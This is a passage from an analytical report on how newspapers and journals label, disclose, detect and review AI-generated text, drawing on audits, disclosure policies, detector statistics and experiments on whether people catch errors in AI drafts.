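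Authorities are only slightly better able than readers to tell whether an article was properly reviewed. Anyone may complain to them about a missing label, but a reader has little reason to complain about what looks like an ordinary article. If an authority did investigate, a signatory to the code could show it a policy and a list of staff, without any record that someone had reviewed that article. The rule against cursory approval is therefore hard to enforce, because cursory and careful approval can leave the same records.

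A named publisher is most useful after somebody has found an error. The publisher's identity was never in doubt at Mediahuis or Ars Technica, but the fabricated quotes came to light only when a freelance journalist and a misquoted engineer found them. Readers had no reason to suspect the quotes, so they had no reason to write to the publisher.

### An audit of 186,000 newspaper articles

The largest body of evidence on what newspapers do without a labelling rule comes from the United States. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed it as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

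Pangram classed 5.2 per cent of the articles as fully AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, so about 9 per cent were at least partly AI-generated. The share was 9.3 per cent at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. By subject, it ranged from 27.7 per cent of weather reports to 4.3 per cent of articles about conflict and war. Pangram can be wrong about individual articles, but it flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released. False alarms at that rate could not account for most of the 9 per cent.

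Russell and colleagues also examined about 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56 per cent of these newspapers' opinion pieces and 0.71 per cent of their other articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, and most of their writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged fewer than one in 200 pieces by veteran columnists.

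The economist, an outside expert who edited a model's draft, is therefore fairly typical of the people who bring AI text to opinion pages. Editors are also least likely to know about AI use by contributors like her. Russell and colleagues propose that newspapers ask outside contributors to state whether and how they used AI when they submit a piece. With such a statement, the opinion editor would have known to ask where her statistics came from.

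Newspapers rarely told their readers about AI use. Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 flagged articles and found five disclosures. In another check of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, 193 of the authors and 188 of the publishers disclosed nothing.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence against the exception. The researchers checked the claims in 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. The errors included fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events.

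Nearly all of these newspapers presumably have a publisher who is legally responsible for what they print. If so, that responsibility did not keep made-up claims out of two-fifths of the AI-generated articles. This supports the EU's decision to require review as well as a responsible publisher, but it also shows how much harm a false claim of review could do.

AI text is more common at small newspapers, which have fewer editors, so some of the difference in this comparison may reflect thin staffing rather than the use of a model. The sample also left out mixed articles, in which a person's editing is most likely to show, so it cannot be used to estimate how many errors remain after a competent editor has done what the Commission asks.

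One publication in the audit, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters, so its bylines gave readers nobody to question. The EU's requirement to identify a real person or organisation targets this sort of publication, and would be a clear improvement here.

Readers may also care where a text came from even if it is accurate. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated answers in *Dear Annie*, a widely republished American advice column. People who write to an advice columnist about a family quarrel want another person to consider their problem, and an editor who checks the reply for mistakes does not give them that. The exception does not address this concern, because it treats a text's origin as important only when nobody has reviewed the text.

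### What newsrooms choose to disclose

Article 50(4) sets a minimum, and newspapers can promise their readers more. In the American audit, of 100 newspapers that had published an article classed as AI-generated, 91 had no public policy on AI. Seven allowed AI text if a person verified and edited it. Under one of these seven policies, "journalists must disclose the use of AI and its limitations to their audience" for AI-assisted content. These newspapers require disclosure in addition to review, whereas the EU rule accepts review instead of disclosure.

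The remaining two, the *New York Post* and the student newspaper *The Michigan Daily*, prohibited generative AI in their content, and *The Michigan Daily* can fire staff who use it. A ban makes disclosure unnecessary only if staff follow it. Both newspapers were in the sample because Pangram had flagged one of their articles. If the detector was right, both gave readers a false assurance that their articles contained no AI-generated text.

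In September 2025 the media newsletter Status reported that Business Insider, by contrast, had told its journalists they could use ChatGPT for first drafts, and that it would probably not tell readers. This is close to the European position, in which the journalist and the editor answer for the article and how they draft it is up to them. An AI draft that a journalist had thoroughly checked could therefore appear without a notice at Business Insider, appear with one at any of the seven newspapers, and lead to its author losing a job at *The Michigan Daily*.

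In March 2026, according to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, *The New York Times* stopped working with a freelance reviewer whose review of a novel resembled an earlier one in *The Guardian*. The reviewer explained that an AI tool had put material from *The Guardian* into his draft and that he had failed to remove it. The newspaper told readers this in an editor's note, but only after a reader had noticed the resemblance. The note describes his reliance on AI and his use of another writer's work as violations of the newspaper's standards. Ordinary fact-checking might not have caught the problem, since a sentence copied from another review can be accurate.

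What managers tell staff about a tool can also affect how carefully staff review its output. The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool called the Content Scaling Agent. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the company tells journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". An editor who believes this has little reason to compare the output with the original. In Europe, McClatchy's assurance could not replace that comparison, because the Commission does not accept even automated checks as human review.

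### China's rule without the exception

China requires labels even when someone has reviewed the text. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate text for the public must add a visible notice to the text or to the interface around it. They must also record in the metadata, the hidden information stored with a file, that AI generated the content and which company provided the service. Online platforms must check for this metadata and add notices. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

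A user can ask for a version without the visible notice. The service may agree if its contract makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must then keep a record for at least six months.

If the economist posted her commentary on a Chinese platform, she would have to declare that it was AI-generated even if she had verified every figure. Readers would then know something that need not be disclosed under the European exception, and nobody would have to decide whether her editor's approval was thorough. But the label would be the same whether she had checked the commentary carefully or never read it.

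It would also depend on her honesty. Metadata stays with a file but is lost when someone copies the words from a chat window into another document. The platform may then have only her declaration to rely on. So a Chinese reader has to trust the signer to admit using AI, while a European reader has to trust the publisher to have checked the text. Where the metadata does survive, it identifies the company that supplied the model. That company cannot correct the commentary, but the publisher identified under the European rule can.

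## The view that readers are owed an account of how AI was used

Under the European exception, a newspaper that has reviewed a text does not have to disclose that a model drafted it. Academic journals, by contrast, require authors to take responsibility for every word of a paper and also to report how they used AI. Researchers are expected to explain how they reached a result even when they vouch for it, as when a chemist names the instrument used for a measurement.

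Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give four reasons for disclosing AI use. Disclosure helps people assign credit fairly, gives readers what they need to evaluate and reproduce the work, leaves a record for anyone who later investigates a problem, and supports trust in the research. These reasons still apply when a competent person signs the work. An author who can defend every claim may still get credit for work that a model did. A researcher who wants to repeat a study needs to know that a model sorted the interview transcripts, even if it sorted them well.

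Disclosure also helps readers find mistakes. A referee who knew that a model had expanded the economist's half page of notes into forty-five sentences would probably check the statistics first, because models make them up. Careful review before publication reduces this benefit but doesn't remove it, because reviewers notice what a draft contains more easily than what it leaves out. An editor could check every figure in the commentary and still not notice that it never mentions large families.

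### Where journals draw the line

ICMJE says journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI. Authors who did should describe how, both in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. Since January 2026, ICMJE has also asked authors to state which tool they used and for what purpose. Failure to disclose may lead to a correction and, in some circumstances, count as misconduct.

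Under this wording, an author who had a chatbot fix some commas has the same duty as one who had it write the argument. Many publishers have therefore added exemptions. *Nature* does not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to the readability, style, grammar or tone of text that a person wrote. The exemption covers changes of wording but not "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". Sage instead distinguishes between tools, requiring authors to declare ChatGPT but not language software such as Grammarly, according to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*. This rule is easy to apply but doesn't separate editing from drafting, because one chatbot can do both.

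Other publishers have stricter or looser rules. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors in its journals to declare AI use even for language editing. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be transparent about their use of AI, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026).

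Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, sort uses of AI by what they contribute. They make disclosure mandatory only if the use is both intentional, meaning that the author used the tool for a specific purpose, and substantial. The table combines their criteria for substantial use with the examples Mirończuk reports for the other two categories.

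| Disclosure | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Making decisions that directly affect the results; generating content, data or images; analysing content, data or images |
| Optional | Editing text, finding references, brainstorming, getting feedback on existing ideas |
| Unnecessary | Incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase or using a larger system that has a model inside it |

Hosseini had previously argued that authors should have to disclose writing assistance too, and *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) explains the change of mind. It argues that as AI becomes part of ordinary word processors, its help with grammar and style will need no more acknowledgement than the postal service that carries laboratory samples. A disclosure would help readers judge a paper only if it identified the tool,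 the prompt and the affected sentences, and hardly anyone will keep such a record while writing. Authors will instead write that they "used ChatGPT to improve readability", from which readers will learn very little. Disclosure may also lead referees to guess that an author is not a native speaker of English and to judge the paper more harshly.

This depends on being able to tell editing from drafting. Hosseini and colleagues think people can, because a model does what the user asks, whether that is to improve grammar or write new sentences. But many requests fall in between. If the economist asked a chatbot to make a paragraph more persuasive, it might add a reason she had never considered. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford reports that Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, objects to exemptions for "light editing" because it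 has no clear boundaries.

Glynn is right about the boundary, but a duty to declare everything might not tell readers what they want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, and opinions varied widely. Respondents thought authors should usually disclose that AI had proposed a hypothesis or helped develop a theoretical framework. The typical answer was "sometimes" for drafting parts of a paper and "rarely" for improving readability. Ratings were lower when the author had done most of the work and supervised the AI closely.

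So these researchers cared more about where the ideas came from than who wrote the sentences. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) similarly found that readers and writers judged the need for disclosure by how AI had contributed, not merely by whether someone had used it.

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, a draft by Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), follows this approach. Authors would ask whether a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Under the draft, they would disclose delegating to AI a decision that experts would normally make, even if somebody verified the result. Several minor uses can also add up to one that authors should disclose. The draft sets no numerical threshold because there is no clear way to calculate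 what share of a study AI influenced.

### What authors report under AID, GAIDeT and DAISY

Authors need to know what a disclosure should include as well as when to make one. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, most of them closely based on the policies of professional societies. None of the four societies they examined specified which details a statement should contain. Three schemes propose what to include.

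Kari Weaver, who also worked on the draft global standard, created the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework. An author using it names the AI tool and reports its use under headings such as conceptualisation, methodology, data analysis, interpretation, visualisation, translation, and writing and editing. According to Xexéo, Weaver designed the statement to be short and partly machine-readable.

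GAIDeT, by Suchikova and colleagues, classifies the tasks that researchers delegate to AI. According to Mirończuk, it groups specific tasks under broader ones and indicates how much human oversight each needs. Under its standard statement, the authors are entirely responsible for the final manuscript and the AI tools bear no responsibility for it.

DAISY is a digital form that generates a disclosure statement from the author's answers to questions about AI use. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, asked 31 academic authors to write one statement with the form and one without it. The DAISY statements were on average 127 characters longer, about one extra sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. The participants preferred the version they could edit, and using the form did not make them less comfortable with disclosing.

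A complete statement of AI use can still be wrong, because authors may not remember what the model did. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people produced ideas and text alone, with AI, or in a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often confused their own contributions with the AI's, most frequently after mixed work. Curated text is this sort of mixture, so authors would do better to fill in such a form while they write than when they submit.

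All three schemes also mainly describe tasks. If the economist reported that AI had drafted her text and she had edited it, her report would be accurate but would not reveal that the model had added a statistic. A description of her checks would help more. Weaver and colleagues are consulting on whether to ask for one, and their examples range from "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content" to an account of which author compared which references with the original publications. The economist could not truthfully have written the detailed account, though she might have signed the general sentence without feeling dishonest.

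### Two declarations for the water commentary

Suppose the economist sends her commentary to a journal that follows Resnik and Hosseini's framework. Suppose also that, after rewriting her nine sentences, she had asked the chatbot to correct their grammar. She has to declare the drafting, the choice of objections and the statistic, because the model generated content in each case, but the grammar correction is optional. A full declaration might read:

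> I supplied the thesis and half a page of notes. A chatbot [name and version] generated four drafts from them. I chose one and rewrote nine of its forty-five sentences. The chatbot selected the objections I discuss and supplied the figure of 23 per cent, which was not in my notes.

A Royal Society journal would also require her to declare the language editing, so she would have to add:

> I then used the chatbot to correct the grammar of the nine sentences I had rewritten.

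The larger difference is in what follows disclosure. Resnik and Hosseini's framework covers only what to disclose, and she has now disclosed it. But the Royal Society allows authors to use AI in writing only to improve readability and language, and the work must not be "primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities". By declaring her use, she would be admitting that she had broken the rule. The editor could also ask for her prompts and the model's outputs, and reject the commentary if she could not provide them. Some medical journals would not want it either. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA updated its guidance in August 2026 to say that authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces.

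The rules also differ for a colleague who wrote every sentence of a commentary and used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. The Royal Society requires her to declare this use, Resnik and Hosseini's framework makes declaring it optional, and *Nature* does not require it.

Writing the first declaration might have prevented the economist's mistake. To state that the figure was not in her notes, she would have had to compare the draft with them, which would have given her a reason to look for the study. ICMJE's minimum, naming the tool and its purpose, does not require that comparison. She could probably have met it by writing "I used a chatbot to draft this commentary" without removing the invented figure.

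### How often authors disclose

Most journals now have rules on AI use, but few published papers contain a disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) covers 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy, and almost all of these policies allowed AI use if authors disclosed it. Only 27 journals banned it. The estimated amount of AI-generated text rose about as fast at journals with policies as at those without.

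He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, about one in a thousand. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated share of AI-generated content was about 40 times that rate.

The gap is large, but in some cases authors may not have broken any rule. He and Bu could not distinguish polished text from generated text, and some journals exempt polishing. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, although some journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted before there was a rule.

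Other counts are much higher:

| Papers | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Journal papers published from 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | 0.1% |
| Articles in medical education journals (cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues) | 2.5% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 64% |

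Computer scientists tend to be more open about AI than researchers in many other fields, and the two conferences took place after the period He and Bu studied. None of these figures is a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the authors who disclosed nothing had AI use to disclose. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters reporting that 3.3 to 5.7 per cent of authors disclosed AI use when submitting a manuscript to JAMA Network and BMJ journals.

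A 2025 *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers is better evidence of deliberate non-disclosure, because it does not rely on software that guesses who used AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports that 17 per cent of mid-career researchers admitted to writing a section of a paper with AI without disclosing it. Another 47 per cent had not done so but would be willing to.

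The statements that do appear are often uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 of them from the two conferences. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, which the surveyed researchers had considered less in need of disclosure. Respondents also expected authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98 per cent of the EMNLP statements and 77 per cent of the ICLR statements did not do so. Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, found a similar lack of detail in 10,000 biology preprints. Only 2.2 per cent both named a tool and explained its purpose. The article puts disclosure of any kind at 54 to 58 per cent in one place and about 30 per cent in another, which makes those figures harder to use.

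### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI responsibly, thinks authors don't disclose AI use mainly out of fear. In *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should (Not) Do About It*, an article for The Scholarly Kitchen, he points out that a manuscript passes several editors and referees, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. The researchers he meets trust their own judgement about using AI but not other people's. Staiman owns a company that edits manuscripts for authors, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he also sees what authors do. The company gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

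Some authors may not know which uses of AI they should report. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he does not report AI if it only helped him do faster what he could have done himself. The economist could reason the same way, since she is able to write 900 words on water pricing, but readers would still not learn that the statistic came from a model. Other authors may not realise they are using AI because it is built into their word processor, and some may know that publishers rarely check.

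Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, suggests that authors may expect a lower score for a polished manuscript with an AI disclosure, but also worry that referees will ask why an awkwardly written one did not use AI. Authors may expect readers to mark them down for disclosing whether or not readers actually do. Shame matters too. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research on "AI guilt", the discomfort people feel when they use AI for work that they think should take human effort.

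He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose AI use as caution while the norms are still unsettled. Glynn told Bradford that not disclosing it is a lie, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That seems fair for an author who had a model draft the discussion section and ticked a box denying it, but too harsh for one who accepted a few suggested phrases under a policy that never defines "use".

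Weaver and colleagues note that when a paper has no disclosure, the authors may have used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, concealed a substantial use, or never thought about it. One remedy is for journals to require a statement in every paper, even if only to confirm that there was no AI use worth disclosing. Authors who had never thought about it would then have to, and those concealing a substantial use would have to disclose it or lie explicitly. Journals already require such statements about conflicts of interest. The objections are that this makes more work for everyone and may stigmatise AI by treating it unlike any other tool.

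Two other proposals differ over who should see the disclosure. Hosseini and colleagues want optional tick boxes for writing assistance, hidden until publication so that they cannot bias referees. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* argues that editors should always receive full disclosure, and readers should receive disclosure in proportion to the risk that AI affected the science. Late disclosure makes sense for grammar, because referees would gain little from knowing about the help and there is a real risk that it would bias them. It would be a bad rule for drafting, because a referee who learned only after publication that a model had written the economist's commentary could no longer ask where the 23 per cent came from.

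### Whether anyone can catch undeclared AI text

An AI-text detector looks for statistical patterns that are more common in machine-written text than in human writing. Schnell shows why even a perfect detector makes mistakes. Imagine that every text comes either from a human source or from an AI source, that both are equally common, and that the detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Its best strategy is to choose the likelier source every time. Its average error is then

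error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sources are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text could come from both). If TV is 0, the detector might as well toss a coin. If TV is 0.9, it is wrong about 5 per cent of texts, and no better algorithm can improve on this without more evidence, such as a longer text.

Real detectors can do much worse. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as machine-written. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 per cent, even though the essays now contained AI text. The detectors used predictable wording as a sign of AI, and it is often found in the writing of people using a second language.

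Newer detectors can be far more accurate. Pangram, the detector used in the audit of American newspapers, had a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent on opinion pieces. A low false alarm rate matters most where AI text is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of those and about 495 human essays, so only 16 per cent of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half of the essays are AI-generated, 95 per cent of the flagged ones are. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag only about 10 human essays in the first case, and about 90 per cent of the flagged essays would be AI-generated.

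A rate from newspaper opinion pieces may not hold for scientific papers, especially those by people writing in a second language. Schnell stresses that test results apply to a detector under particular conditions, and that models, prompts and writing habits keep changing.

Curated text is also hard to classify because it does not come from a single source. A model wrote thirty-six sentences of the economist's commentary and a person wrote nine, so neither "human" nor "machine" is correct for the whole. A detector that assesses passages separately can do better, but it has less text for each judgment. Even a correct result would not show that she had broken a rule. At *Nature*, authors who write a paper alone and have a chatbot polish every sentence need not declare it, but those who have it draft the paper must. A detector may flag both papers. The Royal Society's rule is easier to enforce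 in this respect, because any undeclared AI text in a paper is a breach. Exempting copy-editing gives honest authors less to declare, but it also lets dishonest ones claim that a chatbot only polished their text.

Developers can make detection easier with a watermark, a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words that software can later recognise. Editing weakens the watermark because every replaced word removes some of the signal. If the economist's model had used one, her light editing would have left most of it in place, but paraphrasing the text with a second model that has no watermark could remove nearly all of it. Sadasivan and colleagues, whom Schnell cites, showed that paraphrasing can also make AI text substantially harder for ordinary detectors to find. A watermark may therefore identify authors who don't try to hide their AI use and miss those who do.

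Detectors can also affect how honest people write. Mirończuk cites Hu's warning about a "style tax", in which researchers simplify their grammar and flatten their prose to avoid suspicion. Staiman advises publishers not to invest in detectors, partly because checking for AI suggests that using it to write is forbidden, which most publishers do not believe. Detection is more defensible as a way of measuring a whole literature. He and Bu estimated AI use across large groups of papers and checked the estimates with several other methods, without having to accuse anyone.

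Hosseini and colleagues argue that requiring disclosure of AI writing assistance is superfluous because journals cannot police it. Yet Hosseini also co-wrote a later paper with Resnik and Pennock that defends authorship rules against a similar objection. Resnik and colleagues note that journals could never reliably detect ghostwriters either, and that this did not make ghostwriting acceptable. The two positions are compatible if difficulty of enforcement is a reason to drop only rules that protect little of value. Those might include a rule about disclosing grammar correction, but they do not include a rule about disclosing drafting.

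### Records of the writing process

Hu proposes evidence of how the author worked, such as a documented workflow, as an alternative to detection. Some publishers already ask for parts of this. The Royal Society can request prompts and outputs, and the World Association of Medical Journal Editors asks authors who draft new text with a chatbot to specify all the prompts.

A record contains information that the finished text does not. The economist's chat log would show her notes, the twelve prompts and the first draft in which the 23 per cent figure appeared. An editor could see in a few minutes that she had not supplied the figure. A log would also protect an author whose paper a detector had wrongly flagged as drafted by AI, if it showed that she had pasted in her own paragraphs and asked only for corrections.

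Logs can also be incomplete, because an author can leave out a conversation or use a second chatbot without telling the journal. They may contain confidential data or unpublished ideas, and few editors have time to read hundreds of pages. Weaver and colleagues report that some people find even a description of the authors' checks too burdensome. Asking for a log only when somebody raises a specific doubt would take much less work, but authors would need to know in advance that they have to keep one.

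A complete and accurate log would not show whether the author understood what she signed, the ability that Mirończuk calls authorial warrant. It would also show little about her checks. The chat log would be the same whether she spent an hour in a library looking for the study behind the figure or accepted the sentence because she liked it.

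## Whether people check the AI text they sign

The economist's chat log would not show whether she had looked for the study behind the 23 per cent, but most of the views described so far depend on signers making such checks. Journals let a signature cover a whole paper because the signer can check it. Professor Jones counts as an author only if she vets the draft. A European newspaper can omit the label only if somebody competent has checked the facts. If people seldom check, or check badly, someone is still to blame for an error under these rules, but the rules do little to prevent it.

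### References to works that do not exist

Invented references are the easiest unchecked errors to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a count for medicine in a letter to *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used software to check 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The software compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title, and the researchers counted the reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

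A research team's audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and the first half of February 2026. Nine-tenths of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fake. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

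The audit's rate of one in 277 papers does not measure how often people who write with AI fail to check the text. The other 276 papers include some whose authors used no AI and some whose authors found and deleted invented references. The audit could not determine causes, so some of the fabrications may come from paper mills or deliberate fraud. According to Practical Neurology, the team excluded references without a PubMed identifier. It estimated that 91 per cent of the flagged references were really fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed.

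It probably missed a lot, because made-up references often have no genuine identifier. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references from four collections. Some references never match any database because of typing errors or obscure sources. This share was stable until late 2022, so the researchers counted only the increase since then as invented. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

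| Collection | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central estimate for that month is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Zhao and colleagues cannot identify which references are fake, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their figures. But both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and the arXiv papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

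Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly over many papers, as one would expect if authors accept a model's list and look up only some of it. These authors tended to have published less before 2023, and the rate was higher for single authors and small teams. Later checks removed few of the fakes. An estimated 78.8 per cent got past arXiv's moderators before it announced its one-year ban. Of the invented references in a sample of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 per cent remained when a journal published the paper. Knowing how language models work doesn't seem to protect authors much either. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

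Authors can look up references, but no index exists for the claims in a newspaper column, where errors like the economist's occur. The audit of American newspapers found made-up claims in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles, which suggests that the problem may be worse in newspapers.

### How many planted errors people catch

Counting the errors left in published text cannot show how many the signers removed. To find that out, researchers have to know what was wrong with the draft.

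In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area went through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of them. Only one physician dealt with all four, yet 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

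The messages were short and on the physicians' own subject, which should have made the errors easier to catch. But the sample was small and the messages were part of a simulation. All the physicians also worked from AI drafts, so they might have missed just as many errors in a colleague's drafts.

Clinicians seem to be choosier at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts, although the system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them. Clinicians reject or rewrite many drafts, but nobody recorded which drafts contained errors, so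 these findings do not show how often clinicians miss errors in the drafts they use.

Journalists have let AI errors through as well. In a newsroom experiment in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists made short news videos with an AI tool, and an editor then found 15 major errors, 11 of them introduced by the tool. The journalists had filmed the videos with the errors in them. The tool's share of the errors means little, because if it wrote most of the text, it would account for most of the errors even if the journalists had checked carefully. The more useful finding is that a second person caught errors the first had accepted, as the European rule on editorial review assumes. At Mediahuis and Ars Technica, no second person compared the quotes with their sources.

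*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much wrong suggestions can mislead experts. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

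| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The evidence they needed was in the image, whereas a columnist has to look elsewhere to check an invented statistic.

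People are much better at correcting obvious errors. According to *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, and there is a known original to restore. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. They repaired obvious gaps, but most of them kept some subtle errors, such as a description that put a circle around the centre of a whole neuron instead of the centre of one part. The 23 per cent figure is also a subtle error, since nothing about the sentence looks wrong.

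AI systems, like people, tend to overlook omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it isn't clear how many correct sentences the systems would also flag. Such a tool might well have questioned the economist's statistic, but it would have been less likely to point out that she had forgotten large families.

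Prompting people to think can also reduce over-reliance on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more taxing. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, so people may misjudge what makes them check.

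People's own reports of how much they check may also be inaccurate. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, where 56 people regularly used AI for clinical documents. On average, they said they verified 70 per cent of its output line by line, and 64 per cent said they had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less (correlation −0.31). Even if the 70 per cent is accurate, people can go through a draft and still miss its errors, as physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

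### Whether polished prose lowers scrutiny

Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to judge a statement as true if it is easy to read. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reviews that research and argues that this tendency makes AI text risky, because a model can easily produce smooth prose whether or not the content is true. However, the older experiments concern readers, and an editor with a duty to check might behave differently.

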